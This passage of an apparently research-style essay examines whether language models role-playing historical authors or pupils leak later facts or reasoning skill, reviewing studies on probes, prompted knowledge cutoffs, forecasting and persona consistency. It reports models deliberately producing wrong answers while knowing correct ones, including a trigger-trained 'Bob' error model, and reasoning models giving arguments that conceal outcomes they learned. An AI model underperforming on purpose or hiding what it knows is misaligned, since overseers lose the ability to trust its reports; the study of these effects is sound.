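The capability bound applies to the ability that the simulated author shows, so the model can use much greater ability to predict that author without breaking the bound. Greater ability may even help, since a stronger model should predict more exactly where a child would go wrong. Underwood and colleagues found that models that reason before answering could often identify their own poor imitations. Given a choice between one of their own failed answers and a real period text, the models chose the real text 71 to 84 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from this kind of self-criticism rather than from restricting models' knowledge.

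Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows only that the model is able to make a simulated author exceed the real one, not that it will. Several experiments have found such ability in models that were giving wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and could usually still read the right answer from the models' internal activity. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for a small model that got additions wrong.

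*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models playing historical characters such as Darwin. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate which statements the model treated as true. Prompting a model to play a character, or training it on 300 answers in the character's voice, changed its output but hardly changed the probe's estimates.

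They then had the trained models assert things the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, Llama 3.3 70B stood by these statements only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for statements that were accepted then and are still true. It often gave way while still speaking as the character. On questions whose answers depended on the false belief, it reasoned from that belief 34.5 percent of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and on its own reflections in character, raised the 14.2 percent to 62.3 and the 34.5 percent to 70.1. The experiment tests beliefs more than skill, but it suggests that a lightly trained persona gives way under very little pressure.

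Models that play pupils also leak reasoning skill. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) found that models playing a student usually solve the problem correctly as soon as a teacher says the answer is wrong. In an example from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, playing a seventh-grader, reaches the correct result and then adds a step to arrive at the required wrong one. The final answer stays within the child's limits, but a user who reads the working still sees the correct answer. A limit on the ability a model shows therefore has to cover everything the user can read, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers as the author.

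### Searching the text for leaks

A knowledge leak is often easy to find. A program can search a letter dated 1600 for words coined later, such as "oxygen", and a historian can check the letter's claims against a list of later discoveries. These checks miss leaked reasoning skill, because an argument can use only the words and facts of 1600 and still be far better than its supposed author could have managed. Such an argument looks like the work of a gifted person of the time.

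The leak doesn't show in the style either. Underwood and colleagues trained one classifier to estimate when a passage was written and another to tell real period writing from a model's imitation. GPT-6 Astra's prose scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the requested date, but only 23.7 for passing as human. Detecting a machine's style doesn't help much here, because the user already knows that a machine wrote the text and wants to know whether its reasoning is too good. Training can also remove much of that style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a few hundred examples are enough for a fairly good imitation of period style. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further, and the resulting model scored 88.4 for passing as human.

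But the two leaks differ less sharply than this suggests. A fact can leak without being stated in the text. If a simulated investigator has 16 candidate explanations and the model can identify the true one, the investigator may test that one first, and a reader will see only a lucky guess. Skill is hard to detect in one text, but examiners can measure it over many, for example by giving a simulated ten-year-old a graded test and comparing the scores with those of real children. No such scores exist for the merchant of 1600, so researchers would have to estimate from surviving documents how common a given level of ability was.

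### How common the gifted author was

Some people in 1600 reasoned extremely well, so a brilliant letter from a simulated merchant is not necessarily a leak. A faithful predictor should produce such letters about as often as real merchants would have written them. If one merchant in 1,000 could have written a certain argument, it should appear in about one of 1,000 simulated letters. If it appears in 200 of them, the simulation has leaked skill, although nobody could say which of the 200 letters were leaks.

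The prompt can legitimately change this proportion. Suppose it contains the opening of an excellent argument, which a gifted merchant would write half the time and any other merchant once in 100,000 times. If one merchant in 1,000 is gifted, the odds that a gifted one is writing are about 50 to 1 (0.001 × 0.5 against 0.999 × 0.00001), so the model is right to continue as a gifted merchant. In the same way, an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was evidence of exceptional players. This may be acceptable for Hubinger and colleagues' purposes, because they expect even rare human authors to be fairly safe to predict, but it defeats the purpose of a user who chose a merchant to get an ordinary merchant's limits.

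Drawing many letters has a similar effect. Even if the simulation is perfectly faithful, a user who draws 1,000 letters has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one from a gifted merchant. A user who can recognize the best letter can then discard the rest. A bound based on a typical merchant therefore also needs a limit on how many letters the user may choose from.

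## The case that neither leak can be ranked alone

Both cases depend on an observer being able to tell knowledge from skill. But listing the 16 continuations of the interrupted game looks like knowledge, because a teacher can pass it on, and like skill, because a merchant can do it well or badly. The example can therefore support either case, depending on which label the observer chooses.

Agreeing on labels would not be enough to rank the two leaks, because they affect each other. A leaked fact may be decisive if the author has the skill to use it and worthless otherwise. If so, there is no single answer to which leak matters more. No one writing about simulated authors seems to defend this view explicitly, so the argument here combines philosophy, research on how models store what they learn, and simple arithmetic.

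### Facts, methods and execution

Competence has at least three parts: facts, methods and execution. Facts are truths about the world, such as the speed of light. A method is a procedure that one person can teach another. Execution is how quickly and accurately someone can carry out a method they know, and for how many steps.

Long division takes facts, a method and correct execution. To divide 7,392 by 24, a child finds that 24 goes into 73 three times and leaves 1, brings down the 9 to make 19, writes a zero because 24 doesn't fit, and brings down the 2 to make 192, which is 8 times 24. The answer is 308. A child who doesn't know the multiplication table lacks facts, and one who has never been taught long division lacks the method. A child who knows both but forgets the zero, and answers 38, has made a mistake in execution. If the child leaves out the zero every time, the fault is probably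 in the method the child learned.

For most of history, adults did not know how to run a controlled trial. A ship's surgeon in 1600 who wondered whether lemons cure scurvy could have given them to half of the sick sailors, chosen by lot, and compared the two groups. The procedure requires no later discovery. Suppose that six of 12 sailors get lemons, and that those six recover while the other six do not. If lemons did nothing, the chance of drawing exactly the six who would recover was 1 in 924, because there are 924 ways to choose six sailors from 12. The surgeon now has strong evidence for a fact that nobody supplied, so one leaked method can bring in facts that a developer has carefully withheld.

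Researchers can test execution separately with a task that requires no outside facts and no planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes one whose prompt contains a dictionary pairing words with numbers. At each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Its errors are therefore errors of execution. Such errors accumulate quickly over a long task. A merchant who gets each step right 98 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, completes a forty-step calculation correctly about 45 percent of the time (0.98 to the fortieth power). At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 96 percent.

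Few would dispute that a leaked fact is knowledge and leaked accuracy is skill, but people disagree about how to classify a leaked method. Some researchers who simulate pupils count procedures as knowledge, whereas someone making the case for leaked skill would naturally cite the surgeon's trial as an example of better reasoning.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long had a version of this dispute. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting truths and then applying them. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position, or sees it and can't apply it.

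Ryle's other example is a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see why the conclusion follows. Adding more truths of this kind never helps, because the pupil would have to reason from each of them. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how", meaning that people show their grasp of a rule of inference by reasoning correctly, not by reciting it.

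The interrupted game has the same gap between knowing a rule and using it correctly. Someone who has heard that the stake should be split according to the number of possible endings may list the endings that could really happen, stopping each one as soon as a player has five wins. There are ten, and the leader wins six of them. Six tenths of 80 ducats is 48, the same as Pacioli's answer. This method is wrong because the ten endings are not equally likely. The leader has a 1 in 4 chance of winning the next two rounds, while any ending that takes four rounds has a 1 in 16 chance. A simulated merchant could therefore leak the modern rule and still give Pacioli's answer from 1494.

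Ryle's view was standard until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that, on their account, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it. Part of the support is grammatical, since "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and Mary knows where to find the newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one.

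Stanley and Williamson also replied to Ryle's claim that the intellectual view leads to an infinite regress. The regress arises only if every intelligent act must begin with another deliberate act of considering a truth. But a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately considering it first, so the regress can stop there.

In a harder objection, an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells someone who cannot swim, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes this but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that the learner knows the right fact but does not think of it in a practical way. Critics find the idea of a practical way of thinking obscure, and some suspect that it brings back Ryle's knowing how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to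 a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already perform.

Pavese's comparison is useful for simulated authors. "See how many times 24 goes into 73" is a single step for an adult but a problem in itself for some ten-year-olds, so not every author can learn a method from the same sentence. Both sides accept that hearing a true description of a method does not always enable someone to use it. They disagree about whether the missing part is a special kind of knowledge, but this does not affect what the simulated merchant can do.

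### Ways of reasoning that have a date

Ryle thought that people could argue intelligently long before Aristotle wrote down the rules. If all good reasoning were like that, an author in 1600 would need only talent to write a brilliant argument. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, thought that some ways of reasoning appeared at particular times, so even a brilliant author could have lived too early to use them.

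Hacking's *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers* starts from the historian A. C. Crombie's six styles of scientific thinking: mathematical postulation, experiment, models built by analogy, classification, statistics and probability, and explanation by historical development. Hacking added a laboratory style, which he dated to Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century air pump, and an "algorismic" style of finding procedures for calculation. Europeans learned the algorismic style, along with Arabic numerals, from a ninth-century Arabic book. Long division fits this style, and the controlled trial combines experiment with statistics.

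According to Hacking, a style of reasoning introduces new kinds of objects and sentences, and these sentences can be true or false only for people who reason in that style. "The leader's chance of winning is 11/16" is a plausible example. For someone with no way of counting chances, the sentence may be neither true nor false. Calandri and Tartaglia both doubted their own answers to the interrupted game, which gives this some support.

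Hacking did not count ordinary deduction and induction as styles of reasoning, because people everywhere use them. This suggests separating general abilities from methods that arose at a particular time when assessing the argument that leaked reasoning skill matters more. A merchant of 1600 who notices contradictions and checks every sum is using abilities that someone alive then could have had. But a merchant who assigns treatments by lot is using a method developed later, which makes the leak much like leaked knowledge. Hacking also observed that modern investigators often take statistical recipes from a cookbook or a software package without understanding the principles. A style can therefore leak into a text even if its author uses it clumsily.

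Hacking's dates for the styles of reasoning are less firm than they sound. Whoever wrote the Vatican manuscript seems to have reasoned about chances two centuries before Pascal, when the statistical style did not yet exist. Hacking was describing when communities adopted a way of reasoning, but a capability bound has to describe an individual. Critics also complain that Hacking gives no convincing test for telling one style from another.

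### How models store facts and procedures

The evidence suggests that language models store facts and procedures only partly separately, and that this division doesn't match the everyday distinction between the two. That would prevent researchers from relying on the models' own division to separate knowledge leakage from reasoning-skill leakage.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did early work on which training documents a model relies on, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from the company Cohere, one five times the size of the other, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Each factual answer depended on its own set of documents, and the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential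 documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with others, often because it showed how to calculate a slope in a formula or in code.

So the models had learned both facts and procedures from text, but the procedures came from many documents that each contributed a little. A developer may need to find only a few pages to remove one fact, but removing a procedure could mean removing every page that demonstrates it. Ruis and colleagues tested only simple mathematics, and they sampled a small part of the training text.

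A later study, *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model that has read a procedure can carry it out. The researchers invented short programs and trained models on the text of some of them without showing their outputs. On its own, this taught the models little or nothing about running the programs. Results improved when the researchers first trained the models on 100 other programs, each with 30 worked examples, so that the models learned how program text relates to behavior. Qwen3-14B, which could run none of the test programs beforehand, then gave the right output 37 percent of the time. With this preparation, reading one program could replace up to 100 worked examples. Models still ran a program more reliably when its text was in the prompt.

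This is the closest thing to an experiment on Ryle's distinction. The model had learned a procedure from text but could not use it until it was trained on other procedures. If the result carries over to simulated historical authors, whether a modern textbook leaks a usable method depends on what else the model has learned to do.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They estimated how sharply the model's average error across many texts would increase if the weights moved in a given direction. Directions the model uses for many different texts score high, and those it uses for only a few score low. The researchers then removed low-scoring directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and tested what it could still do.

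| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 percent |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99 percent |
| Factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 percent |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66 to 74 percent |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3 to 16 percent |

Arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, declined more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly found 80 and 160, wrote out the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Its method was word for word the same as before the edit, and only the addition was wrong. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized its arithmetic or that exact calculation needs narrowly specialized parts of the weights. The effect on facts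 was also uneven. The model kept most of its recall of common subjects, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78 percent.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers sharply reduced scores on the same kind of word problem. A wrong total may come from choosing the wrong method or from making a mistake while carrying it out, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

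More recent work gives only mixed support for a clean split between knowledge and reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared models' internal activity on 24 tests. On two science tests that mainly require recall, a simple classifier could often identify the right option from this activity before the model wrote anything. On a logic test and a mathematics test, the classifier did little better than guessing for two of the three models. This would make sense if a model retrieves facts at once and works out other answers as it writes. But for the third model, a version of Qwen, the classifier beat guessing by 18 percentage points on the logic test, close to the 22 points on one of the recall tests. Another apparent difference, in the models' early layers, mostly reflected how the questions ended. The order of the tests changed considerably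 once every question ended with the same word. Wang and colleagues describe all their results as associations, not causes.

Language models may store methods as reusable parts. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) showed this for computer code by changing models' internal activity directly. For two tasks, such as adding up a number's digits and multiplying them, the researchers measured the average difference in activity between requests in several programming languages, then added that difference to a request in another language. The model usually wrote a working program for the other task in the language of the request. The researchers could also use this method to supply both the task and the language when a prompt named neither. They could separately change whether the program used a loop or called itself, but controlling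 this along with the task and language was much harder.

These tests used only four tasks, all in code, but they suggest that the model may represent what to compute separately from how to express it. If so, a prompt that changes only the expression would leave the method in place, and a simulated merchant could use Pascal's method in the language of 1600.

Developers may eventually be able to train knowledge and reasoning skill separately. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes giving models abstract, structured data before ordinary text, so that they learn to manipulate information before they learn much about the world. It reports that this improved later training on language, code and mathematics.

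### When one leak changes the effect of the other

Reasoning also helps a model remember. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) measured whether at least one of many sampled answers to a factual question was right. Models that reasoned first succeeded more often even with many samples, so reasoning gave them answers they would otherwise almost never have produced. Writing more text let the models do more computation, and recalling related facts led them to the one they needed. Splitting hard questions into easier ones did not account for most of the gain. Inventing false facts while reasoning made the final answer less accurate.

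Models may not use this ability fully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction to think step by step still improved factual recall in models that no longer needed it for mathematics or code, and that further training could improve their access to stored knowledge. A leak of reasoning skill may therefore cause a leak of knowledge, since a simulated author of 1600 who thinks at length before writing may recall more facts from after 1600.

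Even when the leaks are independent, their effects may not be. Let c(K, S) be the percentage of attempts at a task that succeed, where K is 1 if later facts have leaked and 0 if not, and S is the same for later skill. Suppose a merchant succeeds 10 percent of the time with neither leak, 30 percent with later facts, 40 percent with later skill and 90 percent with both. These are invented figures. The separate effects are

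facts: c(1,0) − c(0,0) = 30 − 10 = 20 points

skill: c(0,1) − c(0,0) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

Together these would take the merchant from 10 to 60 percent, but the real figure is 90. The remaining 30 points are the interaction:

c(1,1) − c(1,0) − c(0,1) + c(0,0) = 90 − 30 − 40 + 10 = 30 points

Neither leak produces the interaction alone. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each leak adds over the orders in which the leaks could occur. Facts add 20 points if they leak first and 90 − 40 = 50 if they leak second, for an average of 35. Skill adds 30 if it leaks first and 90 − 30 = 60 if it leaks second, for an average of 45. These shares add up to the full gain of 80 points.

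With only two leaks, this rule always gives each of them half of the interaction, so their order depends only on whether c(1,0) or c(0,1) is larger. The leaks can therefore be ranked for a single task with agreed definitions. But the ranking can come out wrong when researchers compare results with different starting points. Someone who adds later facts to a model that already reasons like a modern adult would measure 50 points for knowledge, while someone who adds skill to a model without later facts would measure 30 points for skill. They would conclude that knowledge matters more, even though skill has the larger effect whenever both are measured from the same starting point. Comparing talkie, a historical-only model, with a twin trained on modern text doesn't separate the two effects, because the modern text supplies both facts and methods.

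The two leaks interact when a task needs both knowledge and skill. If success requires having the right fact, with probability k, and using it correctly, with probability s, then c is k × s, and the interaction is the increase in k times the increase in s. The interaction is negative when either leak is enough alone, as when a merchant can reach 55 ducats by quoting Pascal or by counting. Its sign can also depend on whether the effects are added or multiplied. In the invented example, later facts triple the success rate and later skill quadruples it, so multiplying the effects would predict 120 percent. The rate with both is only 90 percent, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale.

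The best available data show hardly any interaction. The experiment by Li and colleagues, which gave small models relevant facts, reasoning training or both, supplies all four values of c. The interaction is 54.5 − 47.2 − 40.8 + 35.3, or 1.8 points, for Qwen and −0.2 for Llama. For Qwen, the Shapley shares are 12.8 points for facts and 6.4 for reasoning training. For Llama, they are 15.4 and 11.2. These results come from one multiple-choice test on which guessing already earns points, so they don't rule out a large interaction in longer tasks. But they are a reason not to treat the invented 30 points as typical.

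The task makes a bigger difference. The table adds two more invented cases, one in which the prompt contains all the facts and one that requires only recall.

| Task | Neither leak | Later facts | Later skill | Both | Interaction | Share for facts | Share for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs facts and skill | 10 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Facts in the prompt | 10 | 12 | 80 | 82 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
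| Pure recall | 10 | 90 | 12 | 92 | 0 | 80 | 2 |

Each leak's share averages exactly 39 points over the three tasks. Adding a recall question would put knowledge leakage ahead, while adding a reading passage would put skill leakage ahead, so the ranking depends on which questions the test designer chooses.

Whether methods count as knowledge or skill can have an equally large effect. Suppose the interrupted game stops at a new score, so that no remembered answer helps. The merchant divides the stake correctly 5 percent of the time unaided, 70 percent with the method of counting cases, 10 percent with better execution and 95 percent with both. These same results give separate effects of 65 points for knowledge and 5 for skill if methods count as knowledge, but 0 for knowledge and 90 for skill if methods count as skill.

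### Averages and the worst case

A supporter of capability bounds could object that only the worst case matters, as with the merchant who lacks nothing but the recipe for a poison. If T is the set of tasks that matter, the relevant quantity is

largest value of c(K, S) over all tasks in T

For the three tasks in the first table of invented figures, the worst case is 10 percent with neither leak, 90 percent with leaked facts alone, 80 percent with leaked skill alone and 92 percent with both. Stopping only the skill leak lowers the worst case from 92 to 90 percent, and stopping only the knowledge leak lowers it to 80. A developer who needs a limit of 50 percent has to stop both, so knowing which leak has the larger average effect doesn't help.

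The objection is right about averages, but it makes the choice of tasks even more important. If T contains every possible task, it includes repeating a single secret, so one leaked fact would break any useful bound. A developer therefore has to specify which tasks are dangerous, what a user could supply for each, and how many attempts the user gets. Stopping the knowledge leak achieves almost nothing if the user can supply the facts.

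The result is different if the only dangerous task needs both leaks and the user can't supply the missing part. Stopping either leak then keeps success below 50 percent, at 40 percent if skill still leaks and 30 percent if facts do. Skill is therefore the better leak to stop if both are equally easy to stop. But if a barrier against later facts fails on one attempt in 20 and a barrier against later skill fails on eight in 20, average success would be 42.5 percent with the facts barrier and 54 percent with the skill barrier. The developer should then stop the leak of facts, even though fully stopping the leak of skill would reduce success more.

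## Whether an instruction can hold back later facts

The easiest way to keep out later facts is a prompted cutoff, an instruction telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing from after a given date. If this works, a developer can use an ordinary modern model and worry mainly about leaked skill. If it fails, later facts reach the text, and the argument that leaked knowledge matters more depends on that happening. Most experiments on prompted cutoffs use dates from the last few decades, so they are only indirect evidence about simulating an author from 1600.

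### Later events that the question doesn't mention

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested prompted cutoffs on three sets of questions. The first has 675 yes-or-no questions about facts that a particular event changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. The second asks for the meanings of 303 words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third has 689 questions, each with an answer that depends on a later event the question doesn't mention.

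The prompt gave the model a supposed cutoff date for its memory and told it to assume that it had never learned anything later, however obvious. On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the first set, 70.0 percent of the second and 19.2 percent of the third.

One question in the third set asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. Someone in 2018 would have answered 2020, the scheduled year, but Covid-19 delayed the Games until 2021. A model that answers 2021 has therefore used later knowledge, even though its answer doesn't mention the pandemic. To answer correctly, the model has to set aside both the pandemic and its consequences.

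The scoring makes all three averages approximate. For the first and third sets, Gao and colleagues offered two options and counted a success whenever the instruction changed the model's answer. A model with no knowledge of the postponement would answer 2020 with or without the instruction and be scored as a failure, though it had leaked nothing. Some questions also have no single right answer. One calls for a 2021 prediction of Nvidia's share price in 2023, and the expected reply, "gradual growth", is only plausible.

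The scoring of word meanings was lenient. A program measured how similar the model's definition was to the older meaning (a) and to the newer one (b), and calculated

a / (a + b)

Any increase in this number after the instruction counted as a success. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 and 0.90 without the instruction and 0.31 and 0.90 with it. The number rises from 0.250 to 0.256, which counts as a success even though the model still gives the modern definition.

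### Two findings about reasoning

Gao and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On the third set, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72.3 percent of the time with one version of the prompt and 70.1 percent with another. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, succeeded 15.2 and 12.5 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded 47.8 and 53.3 percent of the time. Reasoning made much less difference on the first set, where the question names the fact that changed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the third set requires causal reasoning, such as working out that the Games would have gone ahead on schedule without the pandemic.

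Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, appear to have found the opposite. They used the same question sets and the first of Gao and colleagues' prompts, and tried adding "Let's think step by step". They also tried their own prompt, which told the model to restate its cutoff in one sentence, recall relevant facts with their years in another, and then answer. The table gives the percentage of questions in the third set on which each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff.

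| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Cutoff restated, dated facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Asai and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which accepts any answer except the present-day one. GPT-4o scored 28.6 percent on this measure with step-by-step thinking, so it gave the present-day answer 71.4 percent of the time. Guessing among the four options would produce that answer only 25 percent of the time, so the 25.1 percent score is not the result of guessing, even though it is close to chance.

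In one of their examples, the model is asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a cutoff of 2005, and the expected answer is "Never launched". Told to think step by step, the model wrote that YouTube dated from 2005 and had started the program in 2007, then chose 2007. After restating its cutoff, it chose the expected answer. That answer is itself odd, since someone whose knowledge ended in 2004 would not have known what YouTube was.

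The two studies' scores can't be compared directly. With the same prompt and lenient scoring, GPT-4o scored 14.4 percent in Gao and colleagues' test and 56.7 percent in Asai and colleagues'. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which removed cases where a model had no later fact to suppress. This alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4o would have had to not know about three quarters of the later answers, and it wrote the first drafts of the questions. The number of options also differed, and wrong answers that fit neither date can raise a lenient score.

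Comparisons within each study are safer, and the two sets of results are compatible if trained reasoning has a different effect from a request to think aloud. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded long reasoning that ended in a correct answer, which may have taught it to check its initial answers. GPT-4o, when asked for a few steps, may simply write down the relevant facts, including the later ones, and answer from them. The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. OpenAI trained it to reason, it had the highest score when answering directly, and asking it to think step by step hardly changed that score. But neither study isolates the cause, because these models differ in more than their reasoning.

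The type of question also matters. Asai and colleagues built another test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The model must say whether a named event ever occurred, given a cutoff zero to nine years before the event. Here, thinking step by step *raised* Llama's average from 72.0 to 82.2 percent. Recalling the date of a named event gives the model a reason to answer no, but when a later event only affects the answer, recalling the relevant facts brings up the outcome itself. A weakness of the test is that the right answer is always no, so a model that denied every event would score 100 percent.

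A correct final answer can also hide a leak in the reasoning. Another question was whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador, and the model was supposed to have no memory of anything after 2020. Thinking step by step, it wrote that the country's legislature had passed the law on June 9, 2021, added that it had no information from after 2020, and answered no. The test counts this as a success, but a user who reads the reasoning learns the later fact.

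### Forecasts that are too good

A third study found that reasoning models leak more. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably read about them. The outcomes of the other 276 came after every model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast equally well on both groups.

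The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48 percent of the models' advantage on outcomes that were probably in their training data. It removed 91 percent on business questions but 33 percent on politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

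The questions with familiar outcomes weren't much easier. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the others. Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204.

The remaining advantage was larger for the three reasoning models than for the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when the prompt asked for reasoning. Yet 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no explicit reference to anything after the cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues think that these models build plausible arguments for outcomes they learned in training. The comparison is imperfect because they counted gpt-oss-120b and its smaller version as non-reasoning models.

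This need not conflict with DeepSeek-R1's success on the questions about later events. A careful reasoner who knows that the Olympics took place in 2021 can still work out that people in 2018 expected them in 2020. A forecast has no such default answer, so the model has to choose a probability, and knowing the outcome can push that probability toward what actually happened without showing in the argument.

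### Wording and newer models

The wording and placement of a cutoff instruction affect how much later knowledge leaks. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that a cutoff worked better before the question than after it. This is a problem for simulated historical authors, because a letter headed "Venice, 1600" is even less explicit than "Assume today is".

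Ding and colleagues also asked recent models about events that came soon after the cutoff. GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 21 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42 percent. Their test counts any correct answer as a leak, including an honest prediction that turns out to be right. GPT-5.4's rate was 50 percent with a cutoff one day before the event and 7 percent with a cutoff 30 days before, and some of the first figure is probably ordinary forecasting. (Training a small model to criticize answers for using later facts reduced its rate from 77 percent to under 1 percent.)

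Recent models handle obvious anachronisms well. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked models playing historical characters whether they knew of modern things such as smartphones. A separate run asked what the character usually did when the smartphone's battery died, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five options. In 65 percent of cases, GPT-4o denied knowing the modern thing in one run but answered the practical question in the other. The figure was 4.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 6.8 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

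The same models did much worse with people from outside the character's world. In 87.8 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 denied in character that it knew of a person and then answered a factual question about them. For example, a model playing Shakespeare might deny knowing of Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the man who taught her to play chess. The phrasing may explain part of the difference, since the smartphone question addresses the character, while "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like an ordinary quiz question.

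### Characters who know what they couldn't hear

Leaks from training data are hard to trace because researchers seldom know exactly what a model was trained on. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting the fact the character shouldn't know in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion then asks a character who knows no Spanish what the mechanics said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang subtracted the share of replies that used the twin's fact, which could only be guesses, from the share that used the scene's own fact.

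For 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive. When characters chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact also shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points, so models can learn to respect such limits. But whether they do so could depend on details of the prompt. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 when Zhang changed four prompt features together. A developer who tests a simulated author with one prompt therefore learns little about how it will behave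 with another.

Reasoning had mixed effects here too. Turning it on barely changed the average for foreign speech across seven open-weight models, while a higher reasoning setting cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's figure from 26 points to 3.

Keeping the forbidden fact out of the prompt was the remedy that worked for every open-weight model. Before the model replied, a program replaced each event that the character couldn't perceive with what the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away. The average leak fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still used facts they were allowed to know. When Zhang had models do this filtering themselves, they also removed many permitted facts.

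A program can hold back facts only if they would otherwise be supplied in the prompt. It can't hold back the pandemic or Pascal's method, because knowledge of both is in the model's weights. For a historical author, the closest equivalent is to use a model that was not trained on later texts.

### Putting events in order

An instruction to use nothing from after 2016 depends on the model's ability to tell what came before 2016. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this with events whose years the model had already given correctly. GPT-4.1 always put two twentieth-century events in the right order. It ordered five events perfectly 45 percent of the time and ten events 10 percent of the time, but it never ordered twenty events perfectly.

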